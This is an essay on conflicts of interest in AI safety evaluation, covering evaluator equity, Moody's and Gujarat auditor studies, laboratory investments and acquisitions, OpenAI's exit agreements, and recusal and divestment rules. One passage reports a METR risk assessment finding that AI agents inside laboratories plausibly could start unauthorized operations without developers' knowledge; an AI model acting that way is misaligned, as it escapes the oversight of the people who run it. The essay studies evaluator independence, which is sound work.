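Gray Swan has more than 20 customers, according to FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier*. Customers seldom pay the same amount, so some may each account for more than 5% of its revenue, which none would if they all paid equally. A laboratory can also be worth more to a testing company than the fees it pays. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards, the documents in which laboratories describe how they tested a new model, name Gray Swan as a security evaluator. *Investing in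 Gray Swan*, by Wing, one of the company's investors, treats these mentions as an advantage over other security companies because ordinary businesses are starting to expect the same standard of testing. Losing a laboratory could therefore make Gray Swan less appealing to other customers too.

### Moody's before and after it listed its shares

No study has tested whether staff equity makes AI evaluators more lenient. Credit rating agencies are a fairly close comparison. They grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors and regulators rely on these grades, which the borrowers pay for.

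Until October 4, 2000, Moody's was a division of Dun & Bradstreet, a listed company with several businesses. It then became a separate listed company, while its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. After the financial crisis, former Moody's employees told investigators that the company had become more lenient after it got its own share price. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) used the difference between the two agencies to test this claim in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*

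They compared the grades that the two agencies gave to the same new corporate bonds. A recession or a change in the kind of bonds on sale should affect both agencies, so it should mostly drop out of the comparison. An earlier draft, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), gives the figures in notches, the single steps on the rating scale:

| Period | New bond issues | Moody's average grade compared with S&P's |
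|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 5,722 | 0.302 notches tougher |
| 2001–2005 | 2,783 | 0.286 notches more lenient |

The total shift was 0.588 notches. The researchers found no change in S&P's own grading, so the shift came from Moody's. They estimate that a shift of this size lowers a borrower's interest rate by 0.13 percentage points, which saves $650,000 a year on a $500 million bond.

Moody's gave its most generous ratings to the clients it had most reason to please, including companies that issued a lot of bonds, large issuers of structured finance products such as bundled mortgages, and companies in industries where a third agency, Fitch, was competing hard for business. The higher ratings did not predict defaults any better. The shift also appeared when the researchers compared Moody's with Fitch instead of S&P, and when they looked at only one year on each side of the listing.

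Borrowers paid both agencies throughout, so the study can separate the effect of ownership from the effect of who pays. After the listing, Moody's had its own share price, which depended on ratings alone rather than on all of Dun & Bradstreet's businesses. Its executives also came to own much more of the company. The chief executive, John Rutherford, held 178,266 shares in December 2000 and 396,303 two years later. A safety company that only tests models is like the separate Moody's, because the value of its shares depends on one business. The Y Combinator stock that Altman gave OpenAI's early staff was more like shares in Dun & Bradstreet, because its value depended on many businesses.

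However, the listing changed several things at once. Moody's began to judge its executives by earnings per share, revenue and operating profit, and came under stock market pressure that a private safety company would not face in the same form. Options did not clearly become a larger part of pay. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a company gave small option grants to ordinary analysts. It also covers a single event, and Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have affected Moody's more than S&P.

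Witnesses gave conflicting testimony about ordinary analysts. Mark Froeba, a former Moody's analyst, said that colleagues who went along with clients received better reviews, larger bonuses, and more options and restricted stock, while those who resisted received less of each. Raymond McDaniel, who had become chief executive, said he had not seen "any particular difference in culture" after the listing. If Froeba is right, managers can use equity to reward leniency even when each analyst's shares are too few to matter.

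### Who chose and paid the auditors in Gujarat

S&P was not separately listed on a stock exchange, yet the US government sued it in 2013 over its ratings of mortgage bonds. Payment by clients might therefore cause much of the conflict of interest, whoever owns the agency. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of client payment more directly.

Gujarat requires plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who reports too much pollution may lose the client, much as a harsh evaluator may lose a laboratory. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random,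 they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, often less than it cost to collect and analyze the samples.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
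4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. The changes cut false reports by 80%. The plants then polluted less, probably because they expected the regulator to find out the truth.

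Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare the same firm's behavior under each. The improvement remained, which means the problem with the old system was not only that it attracted dishonest firms. Auditors who had reported falsely for plants that hired them could report accurately for plants that had not hired them.

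The experiment tested the combined effect of removing the client's power to choose and pay the auditor and adding checks in its place. Nobody's ownership changed, so it didn't test the effect of equity. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed, but they think the parts depended on each other. Random checks alone, for instance, would have left auditors with a reason to be known as lenient, since the plants would still have hired them.

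The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. A typical audit in Gujarat earned the auditor about $500, and the regulator barely read it, whereas AI evaluators often publish their methods and other researchers read their reports. The two studies also measure different things, half a notch at Moody's and false readings in Gujarat, so we can't tell from them which pressure is stronger. An evaluator that abolished staff options but still let laboratories choose and pay it would keep the problem that the Gujarat experiment addressed. Staff options might make that problem worse, as ownership seems to have done at Moody's.

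### Whether a good reputation is worth more than a customer

Someone who favors equity could reply that an evaluator's main asset is its reputation for accuracy, so staff who own shares have a financial reason to protect it. Kedia and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Adams and Matheson, who wrote in 1998 about law firms. If a law firm's share price reflects its reputation, lawyers who own its stock should not want to trade their independence for a quick profit.

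The reply is somewhat persuasive in AI, because a lab gains little from a system card that cites a tester nobody trusts. Goodfire's managers apparently saw commercial value in independence when OpenAI explored buying the company.

Whether the argument works for the invented evaluator depends on how likely a softened report is to be exposed. Suppose a harsh report has a 50% chance of driving away the laboratory that pays 40% of the revenue. Shareholders' expected loss is half of $80 million, or $40 million. A softened report keeps the customer, but if the truth comes out, every customer leaves and shareholders lose the whole $200 million. Softening the report therefore benefits shareholders only if the chance of exposure is below 20%.

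Some findings would pass that test easily. If a model will help anyone build a bomb, the public will discover it soon after release, so a shareholder has good reason to report it first. Other findings may take years to confirm. An evaluator might have to decide whether the risk that a model deceives its developers is "low" or "moderate", and later events might never prove either rating wrong. Staff who sold shares in a tender offer before a problem came to light would also avoid part of the loss.

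Kedia and colleagues explain what happened at Moody's in a similar way, using a theory by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. When people have two tasks and only one is easy to measure, strong rewards lead them to put more effort into that one. A rating agency can count its revenue every quarter, but it may take years to learn whether a rating was right. An evaluator has the same difficulty with rare or delayed dangers.

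Moody's had been in business since 1900 and had a reputation for toughness. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that both Moody's and S&P later settled with the US government for inflating the ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis. They may have inflated ratings partly because their customers had to buy them anyway. Kedia and colleagues cite the legal scholar Frank Partnoy's view that borrowers paid for ratings largely because regulations made it costly for banks and insurers to hold bonds without good ones. An AI law that required laboratories to obtain an evaluation, but let them pick the evaluator, could similarly make having a report more important to laboratories than its accuracy.

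### Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

A law can also affect the value of a safety company's shares. This became an issue in California in 2024, when the state was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large AI models to have outside auditors check their safety measures. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, testified for the bill on July 2. The center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored it. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a safety company that announced its public launch two weeks after he testified.

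Brandon Gorrell, in the online publication Pirate Wires, argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he was helping to create. Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits of whether companies had done what they said, the kind an accounting firm might carry out. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Gorrell found this unconvincing because such an auditor would still need test results, which Gray Swan's tools could supply.

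On July 25 Gray Swan (2024) stated that it had no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditor. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and remain as an unpaid advisor. The governor vetoed the bill in September, so nobody can tell whether the bill would have brought Gray Swan any business.

None of this shows that the shares influenced what Hendrycks thought of SB 1047. But they did some damage by letting opponents discuss his motives instead of the bill. Staff at any evaluator that sells its services would face the same suspicion if they argued for compulsory testing, even if it were a good idea.

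Hendrycks's divestment from Gray Swan cost him less than some accounts suggested. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an essay by a supporter of the bill, first said he gave away about $20 million in equity. According to a correction in a footnote, the Gray Swan stake was worth much less, and the $20 million referred to shares in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Even so, he may have given up a lot. At the $200 million valuation that Forbes reported in 2026, every 1% of Gray Swan would be worth $2 million on paper, though new investors would have diluted his holding by then.

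Hendrycks has since avoided equity. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he took no shares for advising xAI or Scale AI, a company that labels training data. xAI paid him $1 a year and Scale AI paid him $12. He could practically give up his shares because he ran a separate nonprofit. An engineer at Gray Swan who did the same would give up part of her pay.

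### Laboratories as investors and buyers

Anthropic was one of the investors when Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Menlo, which led the round and took a board seat, also runs the Anthology Fund with Anthropic, which had already backed Goodfire. The fund also invested in RunSybil, whose AI agents look for security weaknesses in companies' software (Goldman, 2026).

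Anthropic had a respectable reason to invest in Goodfire. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* quotes Dario Amodei calling the study of models' inner workings "among the best bets" for making them understandable. Goodfire mainly sells tools, so the conflict of interest would be more serious if the company began publishing assessments of models. Readers might then doubt a favorable report on Anthropic's model, Claude, or an unfavorable report on an OpenAI model, because Anthropic owned part of the company that wrote it.

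Goodfire's staff would have their own reasons to care what Anthropic thought. A young company usually has to raise money several times, and new investors may ask why an earlier one has declined to invest again. If Anthropic stayed out of a later round after a harsh report, the staff's shares could lose value even if Anthropic had sold none of its own.

A companion study by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that Moody's also gave relatively favorable ratings to companies in which its large shareholders had invested. The effect grew with the size and duration of the investment. An owner may not have to ask for such treatment. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway held about 15% of Moody's in 2001, testified that he did not know how it assigned ratings. Anthropic's position as a shareholder is more direct, because an evaluator might judge Anthropic's own models.

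A laboratory can also buy a testing company outright. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, more than 125,000 developers used Promptfoo, and its technology would go into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. OpenAI said work would continue on the free, open-source version, whose code outsiders can inspect.

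OpenAI did not disclose the price. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* gives a valuation of $86 million from July 2025. In a sale at that price, an employee with 0.25% of the company would have received $215,000, before subtracting any cost of exercising options or any liquidation preference owed to investors. That is slightly more than the researcher in the invented example stood to lose if her company lost its largest customer.

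The prospect of such a sale can influence an evaluator long before anyone makes an offer. Suppose a laboratory might pay $300 million for the invented evaluator, $100 million more than its current value. The researcher would gain $250,000 and the founder $20 million. If only three laboratories could afford that price, a report that angered one of them would remove a third of the possible bidders. The evaluator would therefore have a reason to avoid angering even a laboratory that had never paid it.

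A laboratory that buys an evaluator can no longer cite it as an independent judge of the laboratory's models, and rival laboratories may refuse to show the evaluator their own. The evaluator's staff might receive their largest payment from a sale that ended the company's usefulness as an evaluator.

Companies other than AI laboratories also buy testing companies. Beacon bought the red-teaming company Haize Labs in September 2026 and planned to use its work at 45 software companies, according to Dina (2026), in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'*. A testing company that can expect offers from businesses like Beacon has less reason to please the laboratories. CNA's *Cohere moves to buy AI cybersecurity startup AISLE* reports that the AI developer Cohere signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE in October. AISLE looks for flaws in ordinary software, so that sale would not remove an evaluator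 of AI laboratories.

### METR's dependence without shares

METR has no shares to sell and no paying customers among the laboratories, but it still needs their cooperation. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the laboratories have given it access to models and let it use them for free in its research.

In February and March 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge or permission. The companies gave it confidential information and access to their most capable internal models. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it acknowledges that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and explains how this affected the project:

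- Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its confidential information.
- METR objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal.
- In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

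An evaluator can therefore go easier on laboratories without owning anything or charging them a fee. METR still published an unfavorable conclusion, that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR itself disclosed the compromises, and it stands by its findings.

Equity would add a personal financial stake to this dependence. If Anthropic stopped cooperating with METR, the researchers would lose interesting work, and METR might eventually find it harder to raise money, but none of them would lose $200,000 in shares, and the director would not lose $16 million. They also can't make money by selling METR to a laboratory. In a company, the people who decide whether to accept a redaction often hold the most shares.

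Shares can also discourage people from criticizing a safety company after they leave. A former employee may hold shares until the company is sold or goes public many years later, and public criticism of its tests could reduce what she eventually receives. A former METR researcher who thinks METR conceded too much can criticize it without lowering the value of anything she owns. The safety company would have a similar reason not to disclose its own compromises. METR's frank account of its compromises probably did it little harm with donors who value honesty, but a start-up that published the same account just before raising money might have to accept a lower valuation.

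A company has one possible advantage over METR. If it earned most of its revenue from banks and hospitals, it could afford to lose a laboratory as a customer. Under the invented valuation, if a laboratory that provided 5% of the revenue left, the researcher might lose only $25,000. But an evaluator that needed to test the laboratory's unreleased models would still depend on the laboratory for access, as METR does.

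## Conflicts from shares in the laboratories being judged

A researcher who leaves Anthropic to test its models at METR may still own Anthropic shares. METR's nonprofit status doesn't prevent this conflict of interest, because the shares come from her previous job. She would own the same shares if she joined a company such as Irregular instead. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), citing CNN, reports that about 5,100 people, or 96% of Anthropic's staff, held more than $1 million of its stock at the listing price, so any safety organization that hires from Anthropic is likely to hire shareholders.

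Former OpenAI staff have also moved into jobs that involve judging laboratories. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from 2024, named some who had gone to Apollo Research and to the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The post does not show who still held OpenAI shares, and the researcher Jacob Hilton commented that several of these jobs required people to give up or donate such shares.

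The laboratories also employ people to judge their own models, and these people usually hold shares in their current employer.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that AI companies make a basic mistake by giving equity to the staff who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. These companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity. The shares would probably lose value if a company stopped building and releasing models, so the staff responsible for warning of danger could lose huge sums by doing so. Scholl thinks companies could avoid this by paying those staff in cash, which wouldn't require any technical progress in making AI safe.

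Suppose a researcher at a publicly traded laboratory owns vested shares worth $4 million. She will receive another $1 million of shares in each of the next two years, on top of a salary of $400,000. The table compares her potential losses with those of a colleague who is paid the same amounts entirely in cash.

| What happens | Loss if paid partly in shares | Loss if paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| A warning delays a new model, and the share price falls by 10% | $600,000 | Nothing |
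| Managers dismiss the person who gave the warning, who finds a job paying only $400,000 a year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Both | $2.4 million | $2 million |

Cash removes the penalty for a warning that succeeds. It doesn't protect either of them from managers who resent the warning.

One researcher can rarely delay a model on her own. If her report raised the chance of a delay by 5 percentage points, she would expect to lose $30,000. On the same assumptions, a co-founder with $20 billion of shares would expect to lose $100 million. Scholl's argument is therefore most convincing for the few people who make the final decision, who are often founders whose wealth comes from shares they have held since the beginning.

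Shares can also give the researcher a reason to be careful. If an unsafe model caused an accident and the share price halved, she would lose up to $3 million. But she can't lose more than her shares are worth, however many people an accident harms. Equity therefore gives her too little reason to worry about the worst accidents, which matter most to people who work on AI safety.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to take the shares

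In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic, where he would work on the character of its model Claude. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity when he might have to conclude that further training or release was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, especially for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He said shares might bias someone's beliefs about a model's safety, or lead someone who understands the danger to choose what is best for shareholders anyway. He accepted that refusing equity would do a lot to address both problems and would let outsiders see that he had no such stake.

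He still planned to take the equity, at least for now, and to reconsider once he knew more about the job. He could donate some of the money, and he thought many effective altruists should be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their shares, depending on how much they gave and to what. He also cited his security and freedom, including the ability to help his family, pay for his own projects and perhaps raise children. To limit the pressure on himself, he meant to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall.

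Carlsmith was also unsure how a general rule would affect recruitment. If laboratories kept paying in equity and safety staff felt obliged to refuse it, safety staff would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose the better-paid work.

This is a good objection to asking individuals to give up their shares, but a weak one to Scholl's proposal if the laboratory pays the same amount in cash. Anthropic could probably afford to. If it had 200 people in safety jobs, replacing their equity with cash at the company's average of $830,000 per person would cost $166 million a year, less than 3% of what it spends on personnel. The staff would give up any gain on future grants but keep the shares they already own, so much of the conflict would remain until they sold them.

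Carlsmith pointed out that employees may also keep quiet to protect a cash salary. He is right about the example, where the researcher and her colleague lose the same $2 million if managers dismiss them. This is a reason to protect people from dismissal as well, but it doesn't justify leaving them with an additional $600,000 to lose when their warning works.

Another Anthropic employee, who held equity and had pledged half of it to charity, doubted that the shares mattered much. The employee had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and did not remember thinking about the shares while doing so. To this employee, the views of friends and colleagues seemed a far larger source of bias. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The Moody's study doesn't settle who was right, because it could not isolate the effect of ordinary analysts'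 shares.

The employee also argued that giving up the shares would barely change their wish for Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues planned to donate much larger sums to similar causes. If so, pledging shares to charity does little to remove the conflict. One participant in the discussion said that Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. An early employee with $10 million of shares who gives half would direct $20 million to charity. If the match follows the share price, a 10% fall would cost her $500,000 on the shares she keeps and cost her charities $2 million. Some of those charities may be safety nonprofits, which would then have a reason to want a high share price too.

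Giving up shares can make a warning more believable. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI sincerely feared it could kill everyone, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, and that he said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. But he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, so a skeptic could say he might profit from damaging Anthropic. A METR researcher who held OpenAI shares and wrote a harsh report about Claude would face the same suspicion.

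Owning shares may help a laboratory's employees argue for safety measures. One participant in the discussion with Carlsmith imagined an employee telling colleagues that a safety measure would cost her money too, but that they should do what was right. Outsiders have more trouble judging what is in a company's interest, and an outside evaluator's main job is to inform outsiders. The case for giving up laboratory shares is therefore stronger at METR or Apollo Research than at Anthropic.

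### What Scholl's argument means for a safety company's own shares

Scholl wrote about laboratories, but a safety company that grants options to its evaluators has to explain why his argument doesn't apply to them. It could point out that the value of its shares doesn't depend on one model's release. If its staff find a serious danger in a model, other laboratories might buy more tests. This difference is real, but it disappears if the evidence supports a long halt to AI development. Laboratories have little reason to pay for tests of models they aren't building, so staff with options would gain more financially by recommending further testing than by recommending a halt.

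A company could follow Scholl by paying cash to the people who test models and write the findings, while giving options to its salespeople and product engineers. This restriction would barely affect a business that mainly sells monitoring tools, but it would remove most of an evaluator's reason to offer equity, since testers are the people it most needs to recruit.

Replacing the options with cash would be fairly cheap. In the hypothetical offer from a young safety company, the options had an expected value of $531,000 over four years, or about $133,000 a year, which comes to $1.3 million a year for ten evaluators. The cautious candidate with $500,000 in savings valued the same options at $109,000, so a nonprofit could satisfy her with an extra $27,000 a year.

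The restriction could still cause resentment. If the company became very valuable, its product engineers might become millionaires while its evaluators did not, and some evaluators might ask to change jobs. Carlsmith's worry about unequal pay at laboratories would apply inside the safety company. Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't remove the conflict of interest of a founder who owns 20% of the company and decides what it publishes.

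### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had used shares to keep former employees from criticizing it. OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars (Vox, quoted in Willison, 2024). These appear to be the agreements that Todor Markov described in his affidavit.

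The penalty for breaking the agreement went beyond the shares. Extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* show that a former employee would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", which could in principle exceed everything she owned. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. Hilton thought the post interpreted one clause too broadly, and that the clause stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships but did not forbid everything that might make the company less valuable.

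OpenAI had asked departing employees for such promises of silence since at least 2017, when it was a nonprofit and had no shares to take away from people who refused. Someone who worked there that year commented that the agreement did not threaten his equity because he had none.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who now sits on Apollo Research's board, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticize the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. Time reported that about $2 million in equity was at stake. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

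After Vox's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his promise that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents in which Altman and other senior executives had signed terms that put former employees' equity at risk.

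On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company released most of them from the ban on criticism, except those it had also promised not to criticize. The company also said it would remove this ban from future exit documents. Under these terms, Kokotajlo would keep his equity, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

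OpenAI could still have punished critics by keeping them out of tender offers, without canceling their units. US senators asked the company to give up any such power. It replied by repeating that it had never canceled vested equity, which did not answer the question. OpenAI may be unlikely to exclude a critic, because doing so would look very bad. But a former employee who can sell only when the company allows it still has reason to be careful about criticizing it.

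Some people criticize a laboratory even though they hold its shares. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI with about $700,000 of shares that he could not sell until after it went public. Ho wrote publicly that the frontier laboratories were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell when they could, although the shares were a large part of his wealth. But his complaint was about the price, and he might have been more cautious about accusing the laboratories of hiding a danger, since he was starting a company that would sell them training data.

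A safety company that granted options would have the same power over former staff, who may know better than anyone where its tests are weak. Candidates should therefore check whether the company can cancel vested equity or block its sale, and whether they will have to sign anything else when they leave.

### Beth Barnes's sale

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in 2024 that she had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate the equity or give it to another employee. In the meantime, she made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80% of it.

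She had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, but she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take back her equity. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty for breaking the agreement's ban on criticism had never affected her decisions. Signing had probably still influenced her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that laboratories would trust her with confidential information. Selling the equity did not release her from the agreement. OpenAI later emailed her that it would release her from the ban, though she was unsure whether the email was legally binding.

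In her experience, other things discourage criticism of laboratories more than owning shares does. Confidentiality agreements cover what people saw while working there. A laboratory can respond to criticism by becoming less willing to collaborate or by making life harder for the critic's colleagues. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. By her account, selling the shares removed a fairly small part of the pressure on her. The sale was still useful because outsiders can't tell what influenced her judgment, but they can easily understand that she no longer profits when OpenAI does.

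Someone who left Anthropic for METR today could not sell all her shares at once either. Financial Express reports that the restrictions on selling after the listing also cover former employees. Until she had sold them, METR would have to accept the conflict of interest or keep her away from Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's listing has also created a legal risk for evaluators who own its shares. One who finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model may know something that would move the share price, and selling before the public finds out could be insider trading. Mint notes that trading plans, which fix sales in advance, are meant to reduce this risk. A researcher leaving Anthropic would be wise to set one up before she learns anything confidential in her new job.

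### Shares held through a spouse

Evaluators who sell their own shares can still have a conflict through a spouse, whose shares they can't decide to sell. Holden Karnofsky, who used to help direct Open Philanthropy's grants, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. When he moved from grantmaking to policy work in 2024, he cited the marriage as one reason to clarify his role in Open Philanthropy's decisions.

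A commenter thought this might make matters worse, because Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy while perhaps being among the ten people who stood to lose the most money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity and that the decision was hers. The shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect who controlled Anthropic. He added that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whether or not she owned shares.

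The sums have since grown. Financial Express lists Amodei's holding as 241,408,940 shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The remaining fifth of her holding would be worth $4 billion, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost the family about $40 million. She could not sell most of it quickly, because the co-founders must wait 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

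Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Before that, he wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would tend to lower the value of his wife's shares. He did not expect this to reassure everyone, and said people would have to decide for themselves how much his conflict should count against his arguments.

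## Safeguards, what they cost and how they fail

Holden Karnofsky told readers about his wife's shares and left them to decide how much to discount his arguments. Disclosure is the weakest safeguard an evaluator can use, because it leaves the conflict of interest in place. An evaluator can also keep conflicted staff away from particular tests, make them sell their shares, refuse laboratories' money, or limit who owns and controls the evaluator itself. The measures later in this list are generally stronger and cost more, but each deals with only some conflicts. For example, making staff sell their Anthropic shares doesn't remove the conflict created by their options in the evaluator.

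### Disclosure and recusal

METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in the relevant report. It also shows which companies cooperated with its work, labeling 19 of the 22 risk assessments on its list as partnerships. The other three, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models, had no company involvement.

Disclosure hardly hurts hiring, though some candidates will dislike publishing what they own. Readers learn much more from a specific disclosure, such as "one of the four people who tested this model owns over $1 million of the developer's shares", than from a statement that staff may have financial interests. If the same vague sentence appears in every report, the organization has probably stopped trying to reduce its conflicts. Even a specific disclosure leaves readers to guess how much the shares affected the findings.

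A stricter safeguard is recusal, which Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires of anyone with a financial interest in the organization that Apollo is evaluating. A researcher with Anthropic shares can therefore join Apollo but can't test Claude.

The rule as published doesn't cover shares in a competitor. Apollo could let a researcher who owns OpenAI shares test Claude because she has no financial interest in Anthropic, even though a harsh report might help OpenAI. Jacob Coxon could have been suspected of the same conflict when he criticized Anthropic. An evaluator could recuse her from testing any frontier laboratory's models, but then it would have little evaluation work to give her.

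Recusal rules deprive small teams of staff and expertise. Suppose eight people at an evaluator study scheming, and three of them used to work at Anthropic and still own shares. Only the other five can test Claude, and they must do it without the three colleagues who know it best. The rule starts to fail when those five ask the other three how to interpret a result, or when a recused manager still reviews the draft. An evaluator that has hired many people from laboratories but never recuses anyone is probably not applying its rule.

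Recusal may soon become harder. Several posts from September and October 2026 on Apollo Research's *Our blog* argue for embedded evaluators, who would have the same access as a laboratory's employees over a long period. An evaluation organization can fairly easily replace someone on a two-week test, but replacing a person who has spent six months inside a laboratory is much harder, and by then she may know things that would move the laboratory's share price.

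### Divestment, and what auditors and scientists must do

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by requiring staff to sell their shares in AI labs. This ends the financial conflict, as it did for Beth Barnes, but the researcher gives up any later gain. Someone who sold $1 million of Anthropic shares at the listing price of $83 would have missed a gain of about $470,000 when the price reached its December record. The price could also have fallen, but a candidate who expects it to rise may refuse the job.

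A workable rule would give new staff a deadline to sell their shares, such as 60 days after they are first free to sell, and recuse them until then. Repeated extensions, or staff transferring shares to their spouses, would be signs that the rule was failing. METR's short public statement doesn't mention shares, so a candidate who owns some should ask for the full conflict policy before accepting an offer.

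Accountants already work under a strict version of this rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has an auditor independence rule, Rule 2-01, that bars people who work on an audit from directly owning any of the client's shares. The ban also covers their spouses and dependents, and some of their superiors and colleagues. Under such a rule, a person in Karnofsky's position could not evaluate Anthropic.

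Rule 2-01 also bars fees that depend on the audit's result, and it bars the client from investing in the accounting firm. Apollo's policy has similar rules on both points. But accountants can own shares in their own firms, and partners usually do, so they profit when the firm keeps a client. This normally gives them a weaker incentive than a start-up's options would, because a partner mostly receives part of each year's profit and has little chance of selling her stake for a hundred times what it cost.

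Universities and research funders rely more on disclosure and case-by-case review. MIT's conflict of interest policy (2017) defines equity interests as "stock, stock options, warrants, and other existing or contingent ownership interests" in a company, which can include shares that someone doesn't own yet. An MIT official compares a researcher's financial interests with her duties and decides whether they are related.

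Such policies are based on a federal rule for research funded by the US Public Health Service. The rule requires scientists to report their interests in other companies but exempts shares in their own employer. It therefore does not require a scientist at a biotechnology start-up to report her stock options in the company, even when she runs a federally funded study of its drug.

Both systems restrict or require disclosure of shares in the organization someone judges, but mostly allow shares in the organization that person works for. An AI audit law could easily do the same. Anyone reading an AI audit bill, such as California's SB 813 and AB 1405 or Illinois's SB 315, should check for two separate provisions. One would stop auditors from owning shares in the developers they audit, and the other would limit the shares that the audit firm's staff can own in the firm itself. A ban on any "financial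 interest in the audited company" covers only the first.

### Refusing laboratories' money

An evaluator can also depend too much on a laboratory, regardless of what its staff own. Apollo and METR have dealt with this in different ways.

| | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | Generally asks for a fair market fee, which may not depend on the result | Accepts no payment for risk assessments |
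| Other money from laboratories | Accepts no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier laboratories' employees |
| Staff who own a laboratory's shares | Recuses them from evaluating that laboratory | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| Staff shares in the evaluator | Published rules don't mention them | Has no shares |

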